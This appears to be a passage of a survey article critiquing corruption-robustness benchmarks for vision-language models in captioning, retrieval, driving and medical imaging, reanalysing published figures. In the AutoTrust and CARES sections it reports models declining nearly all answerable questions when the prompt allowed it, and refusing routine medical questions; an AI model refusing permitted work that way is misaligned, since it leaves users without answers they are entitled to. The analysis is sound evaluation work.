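The appendix compares captions from five models by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference caption. The averages for BLIP and GRIT, two captioning networks without a large language model, match the printed scores only if the sum of 17 scores was divided by 18. The averages for the other three models use a divisor of 17.

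| Model | Loss as printed | Loss with the average corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| GRIT | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Mini-GPT4 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the published figures, the three models that include a large language model are clearly more robust to image corruption. After the correction, GRIT loses less performance than two of those models do, and their advantage mostly disappears.

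The second problem concerns the visual reasoning results for ALBEF, an older relative of BLIP. It answered 83% of the clean questions correctly but only 51.6–53.5% under the perturbations, including a change in brightness, when guessing would score about 50%. The paper attributes the much smaller loss of a similar model, TCL, to an extra term in its training objective. A fault in ALBEF's perturbed runs seems a more likely explanation, because its accuracy fell nearly to chance under every perturbation, however mild.

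The suite measures image generation quality with FID, where higher is worse, so the impact score must take the opposite sign. Simulated keyboard typos in the captions raised Stable Diffusion's FID by 44% when it generated four images per caption. The team also ran an object detector on the images, which found about 12% fewer of the expected objects when the captions had keyboard typos.

### Corrupted queries and corrupted galleries

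A damaged photo can be the query, as when somebody searches with a bad snapshot, or it can be in the gallery, as when somebody types a description to find an old picture. MMRobustness reports both directions. With perturbed images and clean captions, image-to-text retrieval has damaged queries and text-to-image retrieval has a damaged gallery. This table shows Recall@1 on COCO, with the nearly harmless brightness change as the baseline:

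| Model | Image queries: brightness | Image queries: zoom blur | Image gallery: brightness | Image gallery: zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.5% | 32.4% | 36.4% | 26.9% |
| ViLT | 57.7% | 17.6% | 40.3% | 16.4% |
| BLIP | 79.1% | 30.7% | 61.9% | 31.8% |

Corrupting images seems to lower retrieval scores more when the images are the queries than when they are the candidates. However, image-to-text retrieval is easier to begin with, because an image query succeeds if any of its five captions ranks first, while a caption has only one correct image. Under zoom blur, ViLT and BLIP each score similarly in both directions.

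A gallery in which every photo has the same fault is also unrealistic. Suppose a caption scores 0.22 with the right photo, which is blurred, and the best wrong photo would score 0.27 if sharp and 0.20 if blurred. The right photo ranks first if the whole gallery is blurred, but it loses if the wrong photo is sharp, as most pictures in a phone's photo library are. MMRobustness evidently applies each perturbation to the whole image set, so it can't measure how often a single corrupted photo ranks below clean photos that don't match the caption.

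Later work has mostly left the gallery uncorrupted. *Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* (2024) reuses 16 of the image perturbations and 15 of the text perturbations to build COCO-C and Flickr-C, and corrupts only the queries. In a second setting, both the queries and the gallery differ from the training data, but in subject matter, such as fashion photos, rather than through corruption.

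### Composed retrieval

In composed image retrieval, the query is an image plus a text edit, such as a photo of a dog with the words "change to two dogs on the table". *Benchmarking Robustness of Text-Image Composed Retrieval* (Sun, Gu and Gong, 2023) applies ImageNet-C's 15 image corruptions and seven text corruptions to two existing datasets, CIRR (everyday scenes) and FashionIQ (clothes). Its measure, relative robustness, is the share of a model's recall on clean data that it retains on corrupted data.

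Their results show, indirectly, that they corrupted the gallery as well. They included a baseline that searches with the text edit alone. Its query contains no picture, so corrupted images can lower its score only if they are in the gallery. These are the shares of Recall@10 retained on CIRR at the highest severity, for the baseline and for CLIP4CIR, the strongest composed model:

| Corruption | Text edit alone | CLIP4CIR, picture and text |
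|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 100% | 90% |
| Pixelation | 96% | 91% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 77% |
| Shot noise | 76% | 68% |
| Zoom blur | 55% | 52% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 28% |
| Lower contrast | 19% | 16% |

The two columns are close, especially where the loss is large, so most of the loss seems to come from the corrupted gallery, with the corrupted query picture adding only a little. Sun and colleagues discuss the losses mainly in terms of how models combine the query's picture and text, but these figures suggest that is a less likely cause for CLIP4CIR.

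CLIP4CIR still finds more of the right images because its clean recall is higher, at 80.3% against 51.2%. Sun and colleagues note that on the clothing data, FashionViL often retains more of its recall than CLIP4CIR but has a lower clean recall, 23.4% against 35.9%.

Sun and colleagues also tested small galleries of six very similar images. Models retained 60–90% of their clean recall on these galleries, compared with 40–80% on the full set, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a smaller gallery makes retrieval more stable. Guessing must account for some of this, because a random pick from so few images is right about one time in five or six, which keeps recall from falling very far.

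### Embedding models built on multimodal models

Developers now turn multimodal models into retrievers by training them to output one vector for an image, a text or both together. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the largest corruption test of these embedding models so far. It compares twelve of them with four older models that encode images and text separately, such as CLIP. Each of the 1,145 queries is a photo with a short question like "What flower is this?", and the gallery holds 9,085 captioned images. Because the gallery contains only right answers and close distractors that annotators had labelled, just recognising that the photo shows a flower does not help much.

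Chen and colleagues corrupted the queries with 15 image operations at three severities and left the gallery clean. Average Recall@1 fell by 0.8, 3.8 and 11.2 points as severity rose. Here is a selection at the highest severity:

| Model | Clean | Blur, compression or bad light | Cropping or shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.5% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
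| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 65.5% | 55.7% | 46.8% |
| GME-7B | 68.0% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1% | 58.0% | 71.0% |

The first two models encode images and text separately, and the other three build on multimodal models. Clean performance predicts recall under corruption well. The four best models on clean queries are also the four best, in the same order, on average across all the corruptions. Chen and colleagues write that clean performance does not predict robustness, but this is true only of the size of the drop.

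Typing errors in the question changed Recall@1 by less than a point on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how little the questions contribute, and found that most models did better without them. Adding the question lowered Recall@1 by 11.2 points on average, because "What flower is this?" raises the score of every flower in the gallery. When they replaced the question with a label such as "A tulip", GME-7B's drop in Recall@1 shrank from 7.7 points to 0.2.

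They also report that corrupting the photo and question together lowers scores by 13.6 points on average, while the losses from corrupting each alone add up to only 6.0. Two models account for more than half of the gap. GME-7B lost 45 to 51 points under five of the six combinations, although its separate losses never added up to more than 8. Both VLM2Vec models scored higher with photo and question corrupted than with clean input, under every combination. These results suggest that something else changed between the runs, and running clean queries through the same code would show whether it did.

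### Retrieval that feeds an assistant

Some assistants look up images or documents before they answer, so a bad photo can lead them to the wrong source. Few studies seem to have tested this. *Fix Before Search* (2026) gave flawed query images to three embedding models, and the flaws usually lowered recall for all three. The right repair tool recovered most of the recall lost to geometric distortions, but little of what was lost to blur, noise or cropping, which destroy information.

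*RobustVisRAG* (2026) scores retrieval, answering and the whole pipeline on images with synthetic and real degradations. Restoring the images before retrieval brought only limited gains, partly because restoration can distort clean images. The paper's own training method did better on degraded images and about as well on clean ones. Scoring the steps separately helps distinguish wrong answers caused by misreading the right document from those caused by failing to retrieve it.

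## Driving scenes in bad weather and with faulty cameras

Driving benchmarks ask a multimodal model about pictures from a car's cameras. Many of the questions come from DriveLM, a question set built on nuScenes, a collection of drives that six cameras around the car recorded. Corruption tests use four of its tasks:

| Task | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Perception | Is the object at this position in the rear camera turning left, turning right or going ahead? |
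| Prediction | Which object should the driver notice first at the next location, and what is it doing? |
| Planning | What could the car do about this object, and why? |
| Behaviour | How will the car itself steer, and how fast will it go? |

Driving images can have the same faults as any outdoor photograph, such as rain, fog, darkness and motion blur. One of the car's cameras can also fail while the others keep working, or single frames can be lost before they reach the computer.

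### How DriveBench works

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, which applies 15 corruptions to DriveLM scenes:

- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, fog, snow, rain
- **Objects on the lens:** water splashes, obstacles
- **Sensor faults:** dead cameras, lost frames, wrong colour saturation
- **Motion:** motion blur, zoom blur
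- **Transmission:** bit errors, reduced colours, H.265 video compression

The darkness corruption adds sensor noise as well as dimming the picture. To simulate a dead camera, the program replaces that camera's pictures with black ones, and to simulate lost frames, it blacks out pictures at random. No corruption simulates a frozen camera, which keeps sending an old picture. A model that sees one moment at a time could detect that fault only from a mismatch with the other cameras.

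DriveBench has 19,200 frames showing only 200 moments, each from six cameras and in 16 versions (one clean and 15 corrupted). The clean frames come with 1,261 questions: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behaviour. The other 19,237 question-answer pairs go with the corrupted frames, and 7,000 of them are about the corruption itself. Xie and colleagues also give the models questions with completely black frames, a condition they call text-only.

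They tested 12 models, none newer than 2024: GPT-4o, nine general open models, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM's own and Dolphins. Multiple-choice questions have an accuracy score. GPT-3.5-turbo, as an LLM judge, also graded every answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the 12 models, its grades were:

| Task | Clean | Corrupted | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 24 | 24 | 23 |
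| Prediction | 41 | 38 | 24 |
| Planning | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Behaviour | 39 | 37 | 30 |

### The argument that models answer without looking

Xie and colleagues argue that the models' apparent robustness comes from general driving knowledge and from clues in the question, which gives the object's camera and coordinates. For example, an object in the middle of the rear view is probably following the car. Corruption barely lowers the models' scores but lowers people's scores a lot, so the corrupted pictures have lost information. Many models also score about as well with no picture at all. Xie and colleagues add that unbalanced answers and a lenient judge hide the problem.

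The accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions allows a closer check (all figures in percent):

| Pictures | People | GPT-4o | InternVL2 8B | LLaVA-NeXT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Rain | 80.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| Motion blur | 80.0 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| Darkness | 53.3 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 42.5 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| Dead camera | 80.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 |
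| Lost frames | 40.0 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| No image | not tested | 59.5 | 23.5 | 34.5 |

Weather and blur had little effect on GPT-4o and InternVL2. But losing frames lowered the scores of five of the 12 models by 22 to 31 points, and Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0% to 29.5%.

The figures for people are rough. Each condition used only 15 of the 200 moments, so one answer changes a score by 6.7 percentage points, and the moments mostly differed between conditions. Rain and fog therefore can't be ranked against each other. The overall drop in accuracy is more certain, since people answered 14 of 15 questions correctly on clean pictures and 137 of 225 on corrupted ones.

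### Unbalanced answers

In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own behaviour are "going straight", so a model can score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers, but the answers to the perception questions are still unbalanced. Both LLaVA-1.5 models scored exactly 50.0% in all 17 conditions, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the models always answering "going ahead". That answer must therefore be right for half of the questions.

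The paper compares models with random guessing, which scores 33% on three options. The best model on clean pictures scores only 10 points higher than always giving the same answer would, and GPT-4o only 9. People score 43 points higher. The models therefore gained little accuracy from reading the pictures that they could lose to corruption.

Accuracy on the behaviour questions has even less room to fall. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4o scored 25.5% on clean pictures and 21.5–28.5% on corrupted ones. Because it did only about as well as guessing on clean pictures, its scores can't show whether corruptions such as fog make it worse.

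The way Xie and colleagues chose questions may also have made guessing easier. They prioritised questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, taking a correct answer as a sign that a single picture contained enough evidence. But GPT-4o did just as well on perception without pictures, so this filter may have kept questions whose answers can be guessed from the wording.

### What happens without images

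GPT-4o, Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL 7B and the two LLaVA-1.5 models kept their perception accuracy to within three points when the images were black. Their visual gain, the part of their accuracy that comes from the image, was close to zero, so steady scores in fog don't measure how well they see in fog.

Six other models lost between 17 and 37 points. Qwen2-VL 72B, for instance, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and its judge score on the prediction questions fell from 49.4 to 5.6. The paper's claim that models do about as well without images is therefore too broad.

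A sharp drop in accuracy without images doesn't prove that a model reads the scene when it has them. Five of the six models fell to between 17.5% and 23.5%, well below random guessing, so they were probably declining to answer or giving no valid option. In support of this, some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer when Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question. Naming it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by a further 13 points each for darkness and dead cameras, and LLaVA-NeXT's by 37 points for water splashes.

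Declining to answer is sensible when a car's camera has failed, but here it counts as an error. Scoring it this way also inflates the measured gain from images, because the score without images drops below what the model could get by guessing. Asking the models to guess whenever they couldn't see would separate the effect of declining from the benefit of the images.

Another odd result is that GPT-4o scored lower with some cameras dead (50.0%) than with every picture black (59.5%). If only the missing information mattered, the score with some pictures missing should lie between the clean score and the score with every picture black. Something else, perhaps the wording or the number of pictures, probably differed between the two runs.

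The models could often recognise a corruption when asked directly. LLaVA-1.5 7B identified the type in 69.7% of weather cases and 71.3% of motion cases, but still answered "going ahead" to every perception question. Its encoder evidently registers the corruption, even though this has no effect on its answers about the road.

### Lenient grading

Under the judge's instructions, a multiple-choice answer earns 50 points for the right option and up to 50 for the explanation, including its description of the object, its surroundings and the visibility. A model can earn some of the explanation points with invented details. In one case, Qwen2-VL 72B correctly answered that a car was going ahead and received 75 points both with the clean image and with no image.

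Open-ended questions are even easier to score well on without seeing the image. In one planning example, the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, advised stopping and scored 43 points. Without an image, it guessed that there was a pedestrian or a stationary object, advised slowing down or stopping, and scored 77.

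Xie and colleagues had the judge grade the same answer three times, and it gave lower scores when it had more information. The score was 86 with only the grading rules, the reference and the answer, 65 when they added the question, and 60 when they added a description of the object.

The judge doesn't reliably follow its scoring rules, and its errors don't always favour the models. Oryx picked the right option for 51% of the clean perception questions, which should give it an average score of at least 25.5, but it averaged 18.0. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence than the judge's scores, but they cover only the 400 multiple-choice questions out of 1,261 and leave out planning, the largest task.

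### AutoTrust

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, four of them trained for driving, on the front-camera view. Its robustness section, one of five parts, uses weather pictures from existing driving datasets and questions written with help from GPT-4o. The paper reports no scores for clean versions of the same pictures, so the weather scores can't show whether bad weather lowered accuracy. LLaVA-v1.6 scored 80.5% on snow, 74.5% on rain and night scenes and 71.4% on fog, but averaged 54.1% on the benchmark's ordinary driving questions, which were evidently harder.

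For Gaussian noise a comparison is possible, because Hua and colleagues added the noise to pictures from two datasets that they had also tested clean. The paper's averages imply about six questions from one dataset for every question from the other, which gives these estimates of clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean, estimated | With noise | Declined when allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 68% | 61.5% | 97.9% |
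| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 59.5% | 99.7% |
| Dolphins (driving) | 68% | 64.0% | 0.1% |
| DriveLM-Agent (driving) | 51% | 51.5% | 63.7% |
| DriveLM-Challenge (driving) | 50% | 50.5% | 2.1% |
| EM-VLM4AD (driving) | 44% | 44.5% | 0.8% |

The scores of three of the driving models did not fall. Hua and colleagues suggest that these scores were already too low to fall much. DriveLM-Challenge probably wasn't using the pictures in the larger dataset. It scored 48.47% there on clean pictures, and got the same score when the researchers put false hints or malicious instructions in the question.

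The losses of the two general models are harder to explain. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 6 in one sentence and 1 in another. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, noise with either variance would be almost invisible and weaker than the mildest noise in VLM-RobustBench. The models lost six to nine points, which suggests that the actual noise was stronger.

The last column comes from a run whose prompt allowed models to decline if their training had not covered such data. GPT-4o-mini declined nearly every question, although it had answered 59.5% of them correctly without that option. Its refusals seem to reflect the wording of the prompt more than what it could see.

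### Tests from 2026

Newer driving benchmarks produce faults in different ways. *DriveXQA* (2026) renders 7,885 scenes in a driving simulator, divided equally among sun, cloud, rain, fog and night, and asks 13 questions about each. A program then adds sensor failures, including motion blur and wrong exposure. One track of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) uses corrupted views from several cameras. Its baseline, a Qwen2.5-VL model, scored 75.5% on multiple-choice perception and 59.2% on multiple-choice prediction, but without clean scores these figures don't show how much the corruption lowered accuracy. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of video reasoning, combines clean and corrupted pairs with natural video, so it can report the loss from a controlled fault separately from performance in real conditions.

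Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) report paired results for recent models of up to 10 billion parameters in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They applied glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstruction to four question sets. The glare is severe, adding at least 155 of 255 brightness levels to every pixel within 150 to 300 pixels of its centre.

On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. These questions combine the scene with knowledge of the rules, so a model may not need much of the picture. Losses were larger on 1,117 nuScenes questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing (accuracy in percent):

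| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B (driving) | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| DriveFusionQA 4B (driving) | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

If corruption switched a fifth of a model's answers between right and wrong, the margin of error would be just under three points. In that case, the losses from glare are clearly real for the first four models, but the losses from fog could be chance. DriveFusionQA scored slightly higher under every corruption, as one would expect from a model that makes little use of the pictures.

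Mammen and colleagues conclude that models still make some use of corrupted images, because an uncertainty measure that takes the image into account often separated right answers from wrong ones. A run without images would have tested this directly, but their conditions don't include one.

In their tests, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 42.1% on clean pictures to 29.5% under glare, while its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding its accuracy to the gap gives an average confidence of about 92% on clean pictures and 93% under glare. A system that relied on the model's confidence to decide when to hand over to a driver would then have had no warning of the drop in accuracy.

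## Medical images with acquisition faults

Several of ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as snow, fog and frost, cannot occur in a medical scan, and many faults in scans have no counterpart in photography. A computer calculates MRI and CT images from the scanner's measurements, so a fault in a few measurements can spread across the whole image.

An MRI scanner measures the picture's spatial frequencies one line at a time, and a Fourier transform converts them into an image. If the patient breathes during the scan, the lines no longer fit together. In a simple case, movement weakens every second line to a strength $r$, where 1 is normal. For a picture $N$ pixels long in that direction, the result is

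$$x'(j) = \frac{1+r}{2}\,x(j) + \frac{1-r}{2}\,x(j - N/2)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a copy of the body at 10% strength appears half an image away. Radiologists call this ghosting, and a ghost that falls on an organ can look like disease. Another MRI fault, the bias field, comes from uneven sensitivity across the scanner. It multiplies the image by a smooth pattern $b(i,j)$, so the same tissue looks bright on one side and dark on the other.

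Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, chose corruptions to suit each kind of image, and Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, simulated further faults that depend on the equipment:

| Images | Faults in MedMNIST-C | Further faults in MedFM-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | no MRI data | bias field, ghosting |
| X-ray | four kinds of noise, blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction | scatter, wrong exposure, grid patterns |
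| CT | the same as for X-ray | streaks from metal, false shading from beam hardening |
| Pathology slides | poor focus, motion blur, colour changes, stain deposits, air bubbles | stain variation |
| Retinal photographs | noise, poor focus, motion blur, low brightness and contrast | none named |
| Ultrasound | speckle noise, motion blur, brightness, low contrast | acoustic shadows, reverberation |

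Too few X-ray photons produce the shot noise described earlier. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power, which brightens or darkens the middle tones. Stain variation occurs because laboratories dye tissue differently. It is a harder problem than a colour cast in an ordinary photograph because pathologists use colour to tell cell structures apart.

### MedMNIST-C, the template

MedMNIST-C applies these faults, plus JPEG compression and pixelation, to 12 sets of 224 × 224 pixel images from nine imaging methods. Each fault has five severity levels. The models tested are image classifiers with no language component.

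Di Salvo and colleagues score balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so always naming the commoner class earns no more than guessing. Averaged over the 12 datasets, the results in percent were:

| Classifier | Clean | Corrupted | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 |
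| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on corrupted medical images. DenseNet121 came second on clean images and fourth on corrupted ones, while ViT-B/16, a transformer like the vision encoders of most multimodal models, moved from third to first. ResNet50 did worse than AlexNet, the reverse of the ImageNet-C result. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter.

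They also trained a small classifier on images with the simulated faults. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose by 9.2 points on the corrupted test sets. RandAugment, a generic method of varying training images, raised it by 3.9 points. But for a category of fault left out of training, the gain was only 4.0 points. Medical knowledge therefore helped mainly when the training and test images had the same kinds of fault.

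### Choosing a diagnosis by image-text similarity

To classify a scan with a CLIP-style model, the tester writes a short phrase for each diagnosis, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested this approach with MedMNIST-C and their own suite, MediMeta-C. MediMeta-C applies seven general corruptions (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation) at five severities to five higher-resolution datasets, producing 175 corrupted sets. Applying the same corruptions to every dataset makes imaging methods easier to compare, but the suite contains no ghosting or staining faults.

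The researchers compared OpenAI's CLIP with three models trained on medical data: MedCLIP, BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP. They also built RobustMedCLIP by adapting BioMedCLIP on 10% of the clean training images from several kinds of scan. They conclude that the existing medical models degrade severely under corruption, but their accuracy figures suggest that most of these models already performed poorly on clean images.

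UniMedCLIP scored exactly 39.57% on mammograms when the images were clean and under every corruption. On breast ultrasound, it scored exactly 73.08% throughout. The obvious explanation is that it gave the same diagnosis for every picture. On that assumption, the scores reveal the share of each class, and other models' results turn out to be close to a constant answer too. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the average under corruption, in percent:

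| Two-class dataset | Always giving one answer | CLIP | BioMedCLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 60.4 or 39.6 | 41.1, 42.2 | 46.9, 48.6 | 39.6, 39.6 | 60.7, 60.6 |
| Breast ultrasound | 73.1 or 26.9 | 66.0, 56.1 | 73.1, 71.7 | 73.1, 73.1 | 74.4, 65.7 |
| Retinal photographs | 79.1 or 20.9 | 78.3, 78.8 | 20.9, 21.0 | 78.9, 78.7 | 79.4, 71.6 |

On clean mammograms, RobustMedCLIP got one more picture right out of 326 than a constant answer would. BioMedCLIP nearly always names the rarer class on the retinal photographs, so its error is just as far above CLIP's on clean images as on corrupted ones. Its mCE of 372% therefore doesn't show that corruption hurt it badly. Balanced accuracy, which MedMNIST-C uses, would have scored all the constant answers at 50%.

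Corruption greatly reduces accuracy when a model can classify the clean images. RobustMedCLIP correctly identified 80.1% of clean blood cells in MediMeta-C, among eight types, but only 42.7% of corrupted ones. The three medical models it was compared with scored between 8.6% and 13.8% on the clean cells, where guessing would give 12.5%. RobustMedCLIP's lower mCE on blood cells mostly reflects its adaptation to the task, since the other models were not adapted. Adapting it on 10% of the images instead of 7% raised accuracy on clean images by 6.8 points but lowered it on corrupted images by 2.1.

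Corruption removed most of the benefit of MedCLIP's medical training on the chest X-rays in MedMNIST-C. MedCLIP scored 80.1% on clean images and 53.4% on corrupted ones, while CLIP scored 56.3% and 48.0%. Always answering "pneumonia" would have scored 62.5%.

### Answering questions about faulty scans

*Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) is an early test of how multimodal models answer questions about scans with artefacts. Its 6,600 test items cover three imaging methods and five kinds of artefact, and the only task is detecting disease.

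*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 24,894 question-answer pairs, 18 degradations and seven imaging methods. Three radiologists set the severity levels so that mild degradation leaves the features needed for a diagnosis intact, while severe degradation makes diagnosis difficult but still possible. They also removed 8.3% of the pairs because the fault had destroyed the evidence or the question gave away the answer.

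The team ran 40 models, none newer than late 2025, and asked multiple-choice questions. These are their results over both strengths, with the loss from clean images in points:

| Models | Accuracy on degraded images | Average loss | Intensity | Noise | Blur and resolution | Artefacts | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 commercial | 63.3% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 21 open, general | 55.7% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
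| 10 medical | 61.1% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Medical training made no difference to the average loss. Artefacts, including streaks in CT from too few X-ray views and faults from incomplete MRI measurements, did the most damage to every group. Liu and colleagues say this is because ordinary photographs don't contain such faults. But the medical models were trained on real scans and lost just as much, so either their training contained few faulty scans or the artefacts hide more of the evidence.

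The averages don't justify a term as strong as "cliff effect", which Liu and colleagues use for a collapse in accuracy between the mild and severe levels. If the mild level had not reduced accuracy and both levels had the same number of questions, the severe level would have reduced it by about seven points.

The finding that treatment planning is the most resilient skill has even weaker support. Treatment scores change in steps of about 1.9 points, which implies only 52 answers. The open general models averaged 10.5% on those questions, so their scores had little room to fall.

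Clean accuracy predicted which models would do best on degraded images, but not how much accuracy each would lose. GPT-4.1-mini started at 66.0% and lost 1.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 60.8% and lost 5.1. The models ranked in much the same order on 2,000 questions about scans with real faults. This supports using simulated faults to rank models, but it doesn't show that they reduce accuracy as much as real faults do, because the ranking can stay the same even if every model loses twice as much.

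### Conflicting results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

MedFM-Robust contains 40 perturbations, 28 of them specific to medicine, and tests five multimodal models. Cui and colleagues set severity by SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and structure, where 1 means identical. The mildest level has an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 and the strongest 0.50 to 0.59. Unlike ImageNet-C's severity numbers, this puts different faults on one scale. But SSIM averages over the picture, so a bubble hiding a small tumour would hardly change it, while a slight rotation that hides nothing could change it a lot.

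On 500 medical multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell 36.1 points, from 67.0% to 30.9%. GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points, and MedGemma, Google's open medical model, lost 3.1. Cui and colleagues conclude that medical models are more stable than Gemini. In MedQ-Deg, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 2.5 points.

The smaller loss is more credible. MedGemma's loss was the smallest of the five, so the average over the five models must be above 10 points, but the paper reports that motion blur and Gaussian blur, the two most damaging perturbations in this test, each lowered scores by only around 8 points. The average loss can't exceed the loss from the worst perturbation, so the figures for single perturbations probably leave Gemini out or use other severities. A score of 30.9% is also close to guessing if most questions have four options. Failed requests or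 answers that the scoring program couldn't read would produce such a fall, and the paper reports no check for either. Without Gemini, the results give little reason to think that medical training protects a model.

Locating a structure in the scan was much more fragile. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma to draw a box around the structure named in the question. It succeeded on 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of perturbed ones. The newer MedGemma 1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression and Gaussian noise did the most harm. Captions seemed to suffer least, with BLEU losses below 0.02 even at high severity, but a caption can keep most of its BLEU score while naming the wrong disease.

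MedQ-Deg, MedFM-Robust, CARES and a benchmark in *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) all take questions from OmniMedVQA, so they are not fully independent. The *Perceive and Calibrate* benchmark tests six artefacts on 2,681 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. If some of the OmniMedVQA questions are easy to guess, all four benchmarks understate the effect of a bad scan.

### When the right response is to ask for a new scan

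Radiographers repeat a scan when movement or bad exposure has made it useless. A model given such a scan should respond that it can't answer and that another image is needed. Benchmarks that score every response against the clean image's diagnosis would count this response as an error.

*CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests the trustworthiness of models with about 41,000 questions on 18,000 medical images. Robustness is one of its five parts. The robustness tests add noise to the images and show models unfamiliar kinds of scan, then check whether the models refuse to answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and four are medical (LLaVA-Med, Med-Flamingo, MedVInT and RadFM) and two general. Under heavy noise, the medical models made inaccurate judgements and seldom refused to answer. They also kept answering questions about unfamiliar scans.

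In a separate test, CARES asked the models whether they were sure of their answers. On average, Med-Flamingo was wrong but sure on 59.1% of questions, LLaVA-Med on 38.3% and the general model Qwen-VL-Chat on 17.0%. LLaVA-Med refused more often than the others in another test, but the questions were routine medical ones that it could have handled, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model recognises bad images.

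Newer models are still overconfident. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and defined confidence as one minus the normalised entropy of the answers, so a model that always chose the same option scored 1. RAS also uses normalised entropy to measure uncertainty.

The calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy. It was positive for all 40 models and grew as the images got worse. In one example, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan but missed it when streaks covered the image, although the lesion was still visible. Its confidence was similar both times.

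Liu and colleagues treat a shift of zero as perfect calibration, but a well-calibrated model would score below zero. If such a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, it is right about 70% of the time, but its confidence by this measure is only 0.32. The positive shifts are therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence than Liu and colleagues claim. Their finding that weaker models are more overconfident is less informative, because subtracting a lower accuracy automatically gives a larger shift.

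MedQ-Deg can't show whether a model would request a new scan when it should, because the radiologists removed the images that would call for one. Those discarded pairs would be useful for a second test that includes each ruined scan, its clean original, and a version the radiologists consider difficult but readable. A model would get credit for requesting a new scan when the image is ruined and for answering the question on the other two versions. Models that always request a new scan should score badly on this test, since repeating an X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

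## Corruption tests inside broad trustworthiness evaluations

AutoTrust, a trust benchmark for driving, and CARES, one for medicine, both add noise to some of their images, but general-purpose trust benchmarks mostly don't. They score a model separately on qualities such as truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and robustness, and their robustness tests usually cover unfamiliar images, altered text or deliberate attacks. A high robustness score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a blurred photograph.

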